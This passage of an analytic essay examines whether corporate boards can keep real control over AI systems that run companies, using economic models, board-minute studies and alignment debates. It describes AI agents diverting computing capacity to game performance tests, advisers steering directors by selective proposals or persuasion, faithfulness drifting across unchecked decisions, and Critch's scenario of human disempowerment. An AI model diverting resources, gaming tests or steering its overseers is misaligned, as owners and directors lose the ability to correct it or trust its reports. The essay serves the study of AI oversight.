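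The program also sometimes asks for help when it predicts that the answer won't matter, because it can only learn whether help makes a difference by getting some. A board could copy this by reviewing a random sample of the decisions that the AI made alone. Suppose the AI withdraws from the countryside through thirty small price rises, each of which it considers too minor to mention. If the directors review a random 5% of such decisions, there is a 79% chance that they see at least one of the thirty. One price rise may not show them the pattern, but they can ask the AI why it made the change.

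The theory works much less well for the largest decisions. Kiyani and colleagues guarantee that the rate of missed cases will stay close to its target, but the guarantee tightens only as cases accumulate. If the program asks at random one time in ten, it takes about 30,000 cases in which help mattered for the main error term in their worst-case bound to fall to ten percentage points, at 90% confidence. In the experiments, the error rate settled near its target anyway. But a dispatcher might face 30,000 such cases in a year, while a board sets the company's objectives once. An AI can learn from its record when to consult people about deliveries, but for strategy it will have to rely mostly on what the directors have told it and on its own judgement of what they care about.

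### How much human time survives a rise in its price

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) looked at a person who can either run a project with AI assistance or leave it to an AI working alone. The person is more reliable but costs more. Yan and colleagues assume that each mistake the AI makes raises the rate of further mistakes for a while, because an agent that has misread a file, for example, goes on to act on the misreading. Careful checking by a person weakens this effect.

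Yan and colleagues found some support for the clustering of mistakes in records of real AI agents. One set of records covered coding sessions from five software projects, and another covered 950 test runs in which agents made about 9,000 decisions and failed at 270 of them. In both, a statistical model that took account of earlier mistakes predicted later ones better than a similar model that ignored them. Yan and colleagues describe this work as exploratory, and their labels for mistakes in the coding sessions are provisional.

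They then trained a program in a simulator to decide when the person should take over, how carefully to check and when to hand the project back. It had to balance the project's quality against the risk, the person's time and a penalty for each handover. It scored better than keeping either the AI or the person in charge throughout.

The amount of human time depended heavily on its cost. When Yan and colleagues raised the fixed cost of having a person in charge by two-thirds, from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level, the person's share of the project fell by about four-fifths. It fell from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that began with the AI in control, and from 99.6% to 19.1% in runs that began with the person in control. At the higher cost there were more mistakes and the finished project was worse, but the saving made up for this.

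These numbers come from a simulator in which Yan and colleagues chose the costs and the benefits of checking, so they don't predict how much human time any real company will keep. They do show that when an organisation counts only costs and results and is nearly indifferent between a person and a machine, a small change in price can move most of the work from one to the other. As AI gets cheaper, a person's time becomes relatively more expensive even if her salary stays the same, so managers who keep people involved only for efficiency may drop them quite suddenly.

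Human time also depended on how reliable the AI was. In runs that began with the AI in control, the person was in charge for only 0.9% of the time when mistakes were half as contagious as normal, and for 73.6% when they were one and a half times as contagious. Better AI would therefore remove most of the need for people to supervise the work. But the simulated person was there to catch errors, while a board choosing between refrigerated freight and parcels is setting a goal. The few hours a year this takes don't depend on how often the AI misreads a file.

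Higher handover fees kept the project with whoever had it at the start, which reduced the person's time in runs that began with the AI and increased it in runs that began with the person. Something similar may happen in companies. A board that already has powers has a reason to keep them, because handing them over takes lawyers, votes and new systems, and a company that began without a board would have to pay to create one.

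### Krueger and Greenblatt's two teams

All of this measures what human decisions cost one company. Whether that cost eventually removes people from power depends on how the race works. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued about this in some detail in an online discussion of the paper.

Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control if each AI system were faithful to a particular person. Shareholders and officials want to keep their power, so they could ask their AI systems whether a proposed arrangement would take it away, and would choose another if it did. Krueger replied that asking for advice would be far too slow, because once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that gives people hours or weeks to reach a thoughtful decision is dooming itself.

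Greenblatt said this misread him. He did not object to people handing over the decisions, and he thought that people with a capable and faithful AI would do better to let it decide than to ask it for advice. He cared about who would eventually get to spend the profits. This is close to Christiano's position, and it avoids almost all the losses from waiting, because the owners decide only after the race.

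Krueger then offered a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete, both starting with the people in charge. At the start of each week, each team decides whether its people will stay in charge for another week. At the end of the week, the more powerful team survives. The people in team A tell their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same, provided they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicted that A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

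In the model, between otherwise equal teams, B loses to A if staying in charge reduces B's power at all, even by one-thousandth. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and suggested measuring how much power B loses relative to A, and whether the loss happens once or continually.

He also proposed a more realistic version with two AI companies at the start of a period of very fast AI progress. Company A's only goal is for AI systems descended from its own to have power. Company B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. Governments do nothing. B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every value in that range equally likely.

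If the alignment problem is solved, B's AI can do everything that A's does to gain power, and the people in B can decide much later how to use what it gains. B's AI also has to keep them alive, which Greenblatt thought would use a tiny fraction of the company's resources. If the winner takes everything, B wins almost half the time.

If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that B delays by a month to work on safety, and that this gives it a 50% chance of ending up with AI systems that serve its people. After the delay, B is still ahead only if its lead was originally more than a month. That covers two of the six months in the range, so the probability is 2/6. B's overall chance of winning with its people in control is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it would have been if alignment were solved. Greenblatt's point was that B would then have lost because of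 the alignment problem, rather than because people are slow to make decisions. He conceded that unrestrained competition could in principle leave every person with almost nothing even if alignment were solved, but he saw no plausible way for that to happen.

Someone else in the discussion doubted that people would be cheap to keep. In their example, company A employs one person at $5,000 a month and five AI workers at $1,000 each, while company B spends the same $10,000 on ten AI workers. If an AI worker does as much as a person, A gets the work of six and B gets the work of ten, so investors will choose B. Greenblatt agreed that people might lose their jobs quickly, but said he wasn't disputing that. The example has the person doing the same work as the AI workers rather than directing them. If a company has 10,000 AI workers at $1,000 a month and nine directors at $25,000 a month, the directors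 cost as much as 225 more AI workers, about 2% of the workforce.

### A month lost once, or a day lost every month

Greenblatt thought the two of them mainly disagreed about whether staying in control causes a single setback or permanently slows growth. A company that loses a tenth of its power once and then grows as fast as its rival keeps 90% of the power it would otherwise have had. A company that starts level with its rival but grows 19% a year to the rival's 20% has 92% as much power as the rival after ten years and 43% after a hundred.

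Greenblatt expected a one-time sacrifice to be enough, because an AI that is trying to keep people in control will also help make its successors do the same. Krueger expected the sacrifices to continue. Even a faithful AI might tell its owners that it can build a successor that would win them the race but is only 90% likely to be faithful, and owners under pressure may well agree. If this happens seven times in a row, the chance that the last system is still faithful is 48%. Krueger also thought that it would always take a lot of resources to be sure that an AI is faithful, even when it is, so companies willing to skip the checks would keep gaining on those that weren't.

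Greenblatt's range of leads can also be used to estimate the effect of recurring delays. In Greenblatt's example, B delays once for safety, by one month. Suppose instead that B loses one day every month to board meetings that stop the work. After a year it has lost 12 days, and its chance of being ahead has fallen from 50% to 43%. After 30 months it has lost as much time as in Greenblatt's example, and its chance of being ahead is one in three. If B started with the largest possible lead, three months or about 90 days, the meetings would use it up in 90 months, or seven and a half years.

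Losing a day a month is tolerable if the race is decided within a year or two, and in that case luck matters more than the board does. If the race has no end, any regular loss of time is eventually decisive, as Krueger's model implies. The two of them were disagreeing partly about how long people and firms will have to compete before somebody wins, the competitors make an agreement, or a government stops them.

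It may also be wrong to assume that a board will keep stopping work for one day a month. Directors' salaries are roughly fixed, so they become trivial as a company grows. But a company that stops for a day loses a day's growth whatever its size, and the faster its AI can work, the more it could have done in that day. A board that wants to keep this loss small as AI improves therefore has to stop work less and less often. It could do this by approving purchases in advance, letting work continue while it deliberates, and requiring a full stop only for the few irreversible decisions.

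## Can people who know less than the AI still decide anything?

Suppose the freight company's directors have cut their delays almost to nothing by approving most purchases in advance and letting the AI carry on working while they think about the rest. They still have to choose well. A vote for refrigerated freight conveys only a few bits, but judging whether it is the right business takes knowledge of fuel prices, the condition of the trucks, what customers plan to order and what rivals are likely to do. The AI has that knowledge and the directors mostly don't. The objection is that the AI then makes the decision and the board only announces it, even if the directors keep every legal power.

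### Who has to know the details?

Cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves, has a law that seems to support the objection. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, set it out in the 1950s. If a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different results, so to hold the result steady it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states or responses something has, often counted in bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula as

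V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(E) is the variety left in the outcome, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and K is whatever a buffer absorbs before anyone has to respond.

Suppose 1,024 things can go wrong in the freight network, which is 10 bits, and the board has eight standing orders for dealing with them, which is 3 bits. At least 7 bits of variety remain, so deliveries can turn out in at least 128 ways when the company wants only one, on time. If spare trucks absorb another 2 bits, at least 32 ways remain, so the board's nine directors could never run the network themselves.

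Optimists reply that the directors don't have to supply the variety themselves. Chin and colleagues apply the law to the system that pursues a goal, and someone else can set that goal. A person who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can leave the heating system to cope with a blizzard. The system also has to check the temperature often enough, because even a powerful boiler can't hold 20 degrees if the thermostat rarely takes a reading. If the AI supplies the variety, the directors' instruction can be nearly as short as the number on the dial.

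The directors' instructions reduce the variety of responses the AI can use. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will actually do under its rules, and only the latter helps it handle disturbances. If the board forbids the AI to hire outside drivers, the AI has one fewer way to respond when half of its own drivers are ill. So directors who add rules because they don't trust the AI also make it worse at getting what they asked for.

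The optimists' reply deals with reaching a goal, but the directors also have to pick one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* also states the law as a limit on selection, in which the information available to people limits how much appropriate selection they can do. This applies to the directors because choosing a goal is a selection. The person at the thermostat knows whether she is cold and needs to know little else. The directors know how much risk the shareholders will accept and whether they care about rural customers, but they don't know what refrigerated freight would earn next year. A good choice needs both kinds of knowledge, and the AI has the second kind.

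### The right to decide and control of the decision

Companies had this problem long before AI, because chief executives know more than boards and division managers know more than chief executives. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided, which tends to go to whoever has the information. Aghion and Tirole point out that a country's president really controls only a small number of the decisions that the executive branch makes.

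In their model, a principal (a board, say) and an agent (a manager) have to pick one of several projects that look alike at first. At least one would do serious damage, so neither wants to pick blindly. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. The principal's favourite project would earn her B. The agent's favourite would earn the principal αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match.

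If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, since refusing it would mean no project and picking another would risk the damaging one. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is the best she can do. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

If the board is informed about 5% of choices and the AI about 90%, the board decides for itself 5% of the time. The AI's proposal goes through in 95% × 90% = 85.5% of cases, and in the remaining 9.5% nobody knows enough to act. The directors may refuse any of the AI's proposals, but they have no good reason to.

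Whether this is bad for the shareholders depends on α. The company expects to earn 0.05B + 0.855αB, which is about 0.91B if the AI's interests match the board's perfectly (α = 1) and 0.48B if α is one half. Losing real authority to an intent-aligned AI is therefore a fairly good trade. The directors get better projects than they could have found themselves, though they don't choose them.

One can also work out what the right to refuse is worth. If the board handed formal authority to the AI and could only make suggestions when the AI was stuck, the company would expect 0.9αB + 0.005B. Holding everyone's knowledge fixed, the difference between the two arrangements is

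E × e × (1 − α) × B.

With α at 0.9, that is 0.45% of B. The right to overrule has value only when both sides know the answer and disagree about it, so a board that rarely knows the answer gains almost nothing from the power to approve everything. If the board knew the answer half the time instead of 5% of the time, the right would be worth ten times as much.

Keeping only a few decisions takes little of people's time, and it also lets them examine each one more closely. If the nine directors spread their combined 2,250 hours a year over 450 decisions, each decision gets five hours. Over 30 decisions, each gets 75. Aghion and Tirole describe the same effect in a boss who oversees too many activities, loses effective control and ends up endorsing projects that are poor for her. It also helps if directors start early. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only once the documents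 arrive usually have to approve the annual report, because there is no time left to do anything else.

Their main argument for giving formal authority away is that a manager who expects to be overruled won't work as hard to find good projects. An AI system that already tracks every depot for sale probably won't stop because the board turned one down, unless its training rewarded it for approvals. So a veto may reduce an AI's initiative less than a human manager's.

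The other, less comforting result is that a subordinate may keep quiet about what he knows, because a better-informed boss will overrule him more often. In the model, he gains from informing her only if her favourite project would give him more than a fraction e of the benefit he would get from his own favourite, where e is his chance of being informed himself. For an AI informed 90% of the time, the board's favourite project would have to give it more than 90% of that benefit. The more such an AI knows, the closer its aims must be to the board's before it has a reason of its own to inform the directors. An intent-aligned AI would inform them anyway, because the directors want it to.

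A board that knows less than the AI can still use its veto to block a harmful project. Suppose one plausible project would lose money, and the AI has evidence about it that the directors can check. Aghion and Tirole note that the principal (here, the board) can then refuse everything until the agent (the AI) rules that project out. The directors still can't tell whether the AI's proposal is the best one, but they can avoid the losing project, and the only expertise they need is the ability to read the evidence.

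All of this is about choosing means. The model assumes that one project is best for the board and that the board lacks only the knowledge of which one it is. So the 85.5% figure counts against directors who hope to choose strategy from year to year, as Drexler expects. It hardly applies to Christiano's shareholders, who decide afterwards what to do with the money and know well what they want.

### Setting a limit instead of choosing

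Economists have also studied how much a less-informed person can achieve without learning much. Suppose the freight company has to decide how much to spend on new depots this year. The right amount could be anything from nothing to $100 million, all equally likely, and only the AI knows it. On a scale where $100 million is 1, the board's loss is the square of the difference between what the company spends and the right amount. The AI's training favoured growth, so it always aims to spend 0.3 ($30 million) too much, and the directors know this.

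If the board ignores the AI and spends 0.5, its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the AI decide, the AI overspends by 0.3 every time, so the loss is 0.09. The board therefore does slightly better alone, even though only the AI knows the right amount to spend.

The directors could instead ask the AI for the right number and then decide. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of advice in 1982, for an adviser who can say anything without penalty and whose statements can't be checked. If the directors believed the AI's number, the AI would add 0.3 to it. If they subtracted 0.3, it would add 0.6. The directors therefore can't trust an exact number, and only vague statements can be credible. An AI with a bias of 0.1 can credibly tell them only whether the right amount is above or below 0.3. With a bias of 0.25 or above, it can't credibly tell them anything. The bias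 in the freight example is 0.3, so the advice is worthless and the loss stays at 0.083.

In a 2002 paper, Wouter Dessein compared listening to an adviser with letting the adviser decide. In this example, the board does better to let the AI decide whenever the AI's bias is small enough for its advice to be useful, because the directors lose more by getting an imprecise version of the AI's knowledge than by accepting its bias.

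They can do better still by letting the AI decide within limits, which economists have studied since Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the 1970s. Suppose the AI can spend any amount up to 0.7. When the right amount is below 0.4, the AI overspends by 0.3 as before, which adds 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 to the average loss. When the right amount is between 0.4 and 1, the AI spends 0.7, the midpoint of that range, which adds 0.018. The average loss is therefore 0.054, and the typical miss falls from about $30 million to $23 million. The table shows the average loss for other biases under the best cap for each.

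| AI's bias | Board decides alone | Board decides after the AI's advice | AI decides | AI decides under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 (cap 0.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (cap 0.7) |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 (cap 0.5) |

This is the best theoretical support for the idea that people can set goals with little effort. The directors announce one number, the spending cap, which takes a few bits to communicate. They learn nothing about this year's market, yet they do better than if they decided alone or left everything to the AI. The advantage disappears only when the bias reaches 0.5. The best cap is then the amount the board would have chosen by itself, and the AI always spends all of it.

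However, the directors have to know the AI's bias and the range of amounts that could be right. Suppose they have the direction of the bias wrong, and training made the AI aim to spend 0.3 too little. It never tries to spend more than 0.7, so the cap never applies and the loss is back at 0.09. The directors should have set a minimum instead. If the AI has no bias at all, the cap causes a small loss of about 0.009.

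A mistake about the range is much worse. Suppose the market has boomed and the right amount could now be anything up to 2, but the cap is still 0.7. The average loss is then 0.39, more than four times what the company would lose by letting the AI spend without a cap. If the directors make the opposite mistake and believe the range goes up to 2 when it stops at 1, they will set the cap at 1.7. The AI would never spend more than 1.3, so the cap will not limit it.

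Directors will often learn the range of likely market sizes from the AI. An AI that aims for bigger depot budgets has a reason to overstate the market, so directors need another source, such as the company's own history or competitors' accounts. Checking the range this way is easier than knowing the right budget each year, because the range and the AI's bias probably change more slowly than the market does. It is hardest in a boom or a crisis, when the range itself shifts.

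### What directors do with a chief executive's proposals

Company boards offer some evidence of what happens in practice. Board meetings are private, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained complete minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year for each company, between 2007 and 2009.

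The directors voted against the chief executive's proposal in 0.9% of decisions and only partly in line with it in another 1.5%. They rejected or changed about 1% of proposals on business matters. They got more than one option in only 1% of decisions. About 1% of the items they discussed concerned strategy.

One company lost a major strategic partner, and its chief executive had to find another. He updated the board on the negotiations, made the choice himself and told the directors afterwards. Two meetings later they approved the legal papers. In two other companies, the directors thought the proposed budget was far too high. One board made its chief executive draw up a new one. In the other company, the chief executive answered that meddling with his budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged.

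A low refusal rate doesn't show that these boards decided nothing. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the board refuses a proposal when it is informed and prefers a different project from the chief executive. The refusal rate is therefore E × (1 − α), where E is the chance that the board is informed and α is the chance that both sides prefer the same project. A board that is informed 5% of the time, with a chief executive who favours the wrong project half the time, refuses 2.5% of proposals. A board that is informed half the time, with a chief executive who favours the wrong project 5% of the time, also refuses 2.5%. But if both chief executives are informed 90% of the time, the first company expects 48% of what its best projects would earn and the second expects 93%.

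Chief executives also hold back proposals they expect to lose, and they settle many disagreements before the vote. The minutes also record the directors asking for more information on 8% of items and taking the initiative on 8.1%, sometimes by writing a new policy. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

The directors asked for information and took initiatives most often on audits, purchasing contracts, and staff and benefits. Some boards also forced out the chief executive. Four of the eleven companies replaced theirs that year or were doing so, and at least two of the four departures that looked voluntary were not. In one of those cases, the company's operating figures got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board, and some directors still took many months to tell him he should go. Directors who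 can't judge whether a depot is worth buying can apparently still tell, though slowly, that the chief executive is doing badly. A board could likewise replace an AI or change its instructions, as long as a better system is for sale and the board still receives the figures when they are bad.

The sample is small and unusual. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned a flat $185 to $350 a meeting, and the chief executive attended nearly all the meetings. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active, though they note that older studies based on interviews with directors of large listed companies found similar results.

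### Honest advisers can still choose the question

If an adviser has its own aims, the first remedy is to make sure it doesn't lie. Developers can work towards this, for instance by scoring advisers the way Drexler recommends, so that they gain nothing by exaggerating. But an adviser that is honest about every fact can still choose which proposal the board sees.

Suppose the company now spends $10 million a year on depots, the directors would be happiest with $40 million, and they dislike overspending as much as underspending. An AI that favours growth offers a single proposal of $69 million. The directors approve it because it is $29 million above their ideal, while current spending is $30 million below it. This can happen even if every figure in the papers they receive is true. The Israeli boards were given only one option in 99% of decisions, so they were in this position whenever they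 lacked a view of their own.

When the directors ask the AI for three options, they have to say what the options must include, for example one that spends less than $50 million and one that changes nothing. Otherwise the AI can offer $65 million, $67 million and $69 million, which leaves them little to choose between. They can set these requirements without knowing anything about depots, in one sentence that they can reuse every year.

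Persuasion is harder to guard against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main design, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics, got paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

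Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at each point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' writing speed and cut its replies from about 294 words to about 51, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

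Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from how much it could write and how fast. A board can reduce that advantage by setting a page limit and refusing to argue with its AI adviser in real time. But the directors then learn less too, because if the AI has chosen its facts fairly, the ones that persuade them are also the ones they need. A page limit also gives the AI more reason to pick the most persuasive facts. And an AI that argues as well as world-champion debaters can still sway a board.

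The participants were members of the public in a single conversation about politics, with nothing to lose by changing their minds, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. Directors have colleagues, weeks to think and their own money or reputation at stake. But they also deal with the same adviser for years, and it could learn what convinces each of them. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller with people who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points against 7.0, so knowledge protects people only a little. Directors would be rash to rely on noticing when an AI adviser is steering them.

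### Rival advisers and audits

A board could instead use two AI advisers with opposing goals. If one AI's score rises with the size of the depot budget and the other's falls, each has a reason to bring up facts the other leaves out. Courts use opposing lawyers for a similar reason. This works best when the directors can check the evidence, because otherwise they are only choosing between two confident accounts.

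Rival advisers are much less useful when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two AI systems misses a serious flaw in a plan 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. But suppose both come from the same developer or were trained on much the same data, and no system of that kind would detect 8% of such flaws. Both then miss the flaw about 8% of the time, and adding a third or even a tenth similar adviser makes almost no difference. The directors could be worse off with two confident reports that agree than with one report they doubt. It would make sense for them to buy advice from different developers and to keep an adviser, perhaps a person who has run depots, who makes different kinds of mistakes.

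Directors also don't always want to choose. One of the Israeli boards was given two rival sets of assumptions for the company's accounts, each with its own backers, and the choice between them changed the figures dramatically. The directors refused to pick and told the parties to agree. The dispute went on for several months, until the board had no other option and took a side. In other cases, directors who asked for alternatives usually wanted management's recommendation as well.

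People need to know less to audit a decision than to approve it in advance, because it is easier to find out what a depot earned than to predict what it will earn. Aghion and Tirole discuss a version in which the agent acts without permission and the principal checks afterwards, overruling him only if she discovers a loss bigger than the cost of reversing the decision. If reselling a depot would cost $3 million, the board reverses the purchase only when it finds that keeping the depot would lose more than that. The AI never has to wait for approval. This suits purchases that the company can resell, but not a merger, or a price war that has already bankrupted a supplier.

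An auditor needs to understand the books, and if the auditor is another AI, it may make the same mistakes as the first. But the board can test an auditor by planting a few errors in old accounts and counting how many the auditor finds. It has no similar test for advice about next year.

### Would the market expose an AI that wastes its owner's capacity?

Directors might also rely on competition. If the AI is quietly using the company's resources for something else, profits should fall, and the board can see profits without understanding freight.

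In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy where this could happen. Each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as getting good scores on performance tests without doing the work the tests were meant to measure. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score. Pinter credits Aghion and Tirole with the underlying idea that the owner keeps formal authority but can't reverse what the agent has already done with the capacity.

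In this model, the owner knows exactly what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity, so better information alone would not prevent the diversion.

Falling wages limit diversion to some extent. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with their employees, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and since the agent cares somewhat about profit, it diverts less than it otherwise would. But in the model, diversion also raises the risk of an accident that destroys part of everyone's output, as when an AI's unauthorised actions damage other companies' systems. An accident cuts profits but not test scores, so a higher risk gives agents less reason to do useful work. With Pinter's illustrative numbers, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3%, 35%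 or 87% of their capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect from one another.

A board that judges its AI by comparing the company with its rivals will notice if only its own AI wastes a fifth of its capacity, because the company will fall behind. But the directors can't detect the waste this way if every firm's AI wastes as much.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification that reduces the agent's incentive to divert. Extra checking does not necessarily leave people better off, because when every firm does more of it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. A small shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off if firms make it together. A firm acting alone pays for all of its checks, while part of the gain, the lower risk of a shared accident, goes to everyone else, including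 its competitors.

How much diversion to expect is an empirical question that the model can't settle. For a rough idea, Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and the estimates come from the same kind of system whose conduct is in doubt. A board would learn more from auditing what its own AI did with last year's computing budget.

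## Does faster competition leave time for human decisions?

The freight company's directors can keep their delays short as long as they face about as many decisions about goals as before. But if every firm in the industry competes by using AI to plan, price and build faster, the January plan to expand refrigerated freight may be out of date by March. The directors would then have to choose more often, with less time to prepare each choice.

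### How often would a board have to meet?

Some goals don't change when rivals speed up. Shareholders who want a steady income and decent service for rural customers will probably want the same things next year. A strategy such as refrigerated freight depends on fuel prices, customers' orders and what other firms are building, so it needs revising as quickly as those change. Faster competition is therefore a small problem for the owners in Christiano's account, who decide at the end what the money is for, but a bigger one for anyone who hopes, as Drexler does, that people will keep choosing strategy.

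A simple model gives an idea of how much bigger. Suppose each revision of the strategy costs the company c, in directors' time and held-up work. Between revisions the strategy gets worse, and the company's weekly loss from it grows by a dollars every week. If the board revises every T weeks, the average weekly cost is

c/T + aT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/a). With a revision costing $500,000 and a weekly loss that grows by $10,000 a week, the board should revise every ten weeks.

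If the market starts to change 100 times as fast, the weekly loss from an outdated strategy grows by $1 million a week, and the best interval between board meetings falls to one week. The board meets only ten times as often because using a somewhat outdated strategy is cheaper than holding 100 times as many meetings. With five hours of reading and a day of discussion for each meeting, a director would work nearly 700 hours a year, which is a demanding part-time job. But if the company also does 100 times as much business in a week, the loss from an outdated strategy is multiplied by 100 again. The best interval is then about 17 hours, which is too short for directors to read the papers, meet and sleep.

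Competition is unlikely to leave a freight company too little time for human decisions, because its trucks and customers are slow. A firm that sells software or trades shares could come much closer to that point.

It isn't clear that strategies were already going out of date faster before AI. Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli reported in 2005 that companies' spells of outstanding performance had been getting shorter, but Gerry McNamara, Paul Vaaler and Cynthia Devers had found no lasting trend of that kind in 2003.

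### Boards that tell the AI to stop asking

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how boards might give up their meetings without anyone forcing them to. A multipolar world has many powerful actors. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to go the same way whoever carries out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one person's.

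In Critch's main story, companies buy software that can do managers' jobs, and firms that are slow to automate fall behind. The automated firms trade with one another faster and faster until regulators, and even their own boards, can't tell what they are doing. In one version AI takes over management first, and in another it starts with engineering. Both end with companies using up the farmland, water and air that people need, and nobody can stop them.

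In the discussion below the essay, Christiano asked why a faithful automated chief executive wouldn't sit down with its board and explain what was going wrong. Critch answered that by then the board would have told it to stop holding such meetings. In his scenario, the board and the AI at first hold regular "alignment check-ins", at which the directors correct the AI's understanding of what they want. Then the directors notice that the meetings are slowing the company down and tell the AI to act without them. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never reach an agreement.

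Competition can lead two companies to drop human check-ins even when both would be better off keeping them. Suppose, for illustration, that check-ins improve a company's decisions by $4 million a year but slow it down, and that the faster of two rivals takes $6 million a year from the other. Compared with both dropping check-ins, each company gains $4 million if both keep them. If only one drops them, it gains $6 million and its rival loses $2 million. Each company does better by dropping its check-ins whatever the other does, so both drop them and miss out on the $4 million. If speed were worth only $3 million, each would do better to keep them.

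Christiano disputed that the AI in this story was well aligned. He considered it a textbook case of misalignment to keep the directors happy with each decision while drifting further from what they want. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and will return them only if you check on him every day. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought the story described ordinary misalignment, in which the systems don't serve their owners' goals. She added that people with faithful AI systems could let those systems work out how to cooperate.

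Critch thought it unsafe to treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If an AI kept 99.99% of its faithfulness to the board after each unchecked decision, it would have 99% left after 100 decisions and 37% after 10,000. An AI that makes 100 important decisions a day would reach 10,000 in just over three months.

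Those figures assume that each error makes the next one more likely, which may not be true. A clerk who misreads one order in 10,000 doesn't become more likely to misread the next. An AI trying to do what the board wants would look for its own mistakes and correct them. Errors are more likely to build up if the AI learns from its own results or designs its successors, because a small distortion then carries over into later versions.

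Another participant suggested that the two men had different kinds of check-in in mind. An AI that needs check-ins may be only slightly misaligned if a small team can do each one in a couple of days, but Christiano's diagnosis is more convincing if each takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI. Christiano conceded that many customers would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that passed its audits and kept the board content, so the market might not push developers to fix the problem.

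Christiano seems right that the extinction in the story requires a serious failure of alignment. But check-ins let directors make choices as well as correct the AI. Better alignment reduces the need for correction, but it doesn't help the directors choose. If a perfectly faithful AI expanded refrigerated freight exactly as the directors would have wished, they still wouldn't have made the decision themselves.

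### Could governments call a halt?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, thought Critch's story left out governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion in 2021, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of about $130 trillion. He argued that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction. If their AI advisers at least didn't lie about a coming catastrophe, their leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought there were few enough of these governments to reach a bargain, and that they could give up a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He thought this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

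Critch asked Shulman how likely a race to the bottom was. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would each loosen their control over technology until it killed everyone. Shulman conceded that America and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Shulman's argument is strongest for disasters that leaders can see coming and would not survive. A government has much less reason to step in when freight companies hold fewer board meetings. The companies can't easily fix this themselves, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down, as Critch noted.

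However, a government can slow all competitors at once. American companies that plan a large merger must notify the authorities and normally wait 30 days before completing it. The wait does not favor either of two competing American bidders, and it gives directors time to think. A rule requiring human approval for certain decisions could work the same way, though a company might escape it by moving abroad.

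### What happened to firms that had to hurry

*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) examines which companies coped best with sudden change. It compares companies that left more decisions to local plant managers with companies that kept them at headquarters. The data come from surveys covering ten rich countries and, separately, American plants. The survey questions included how much a plant manager could invest without permission.

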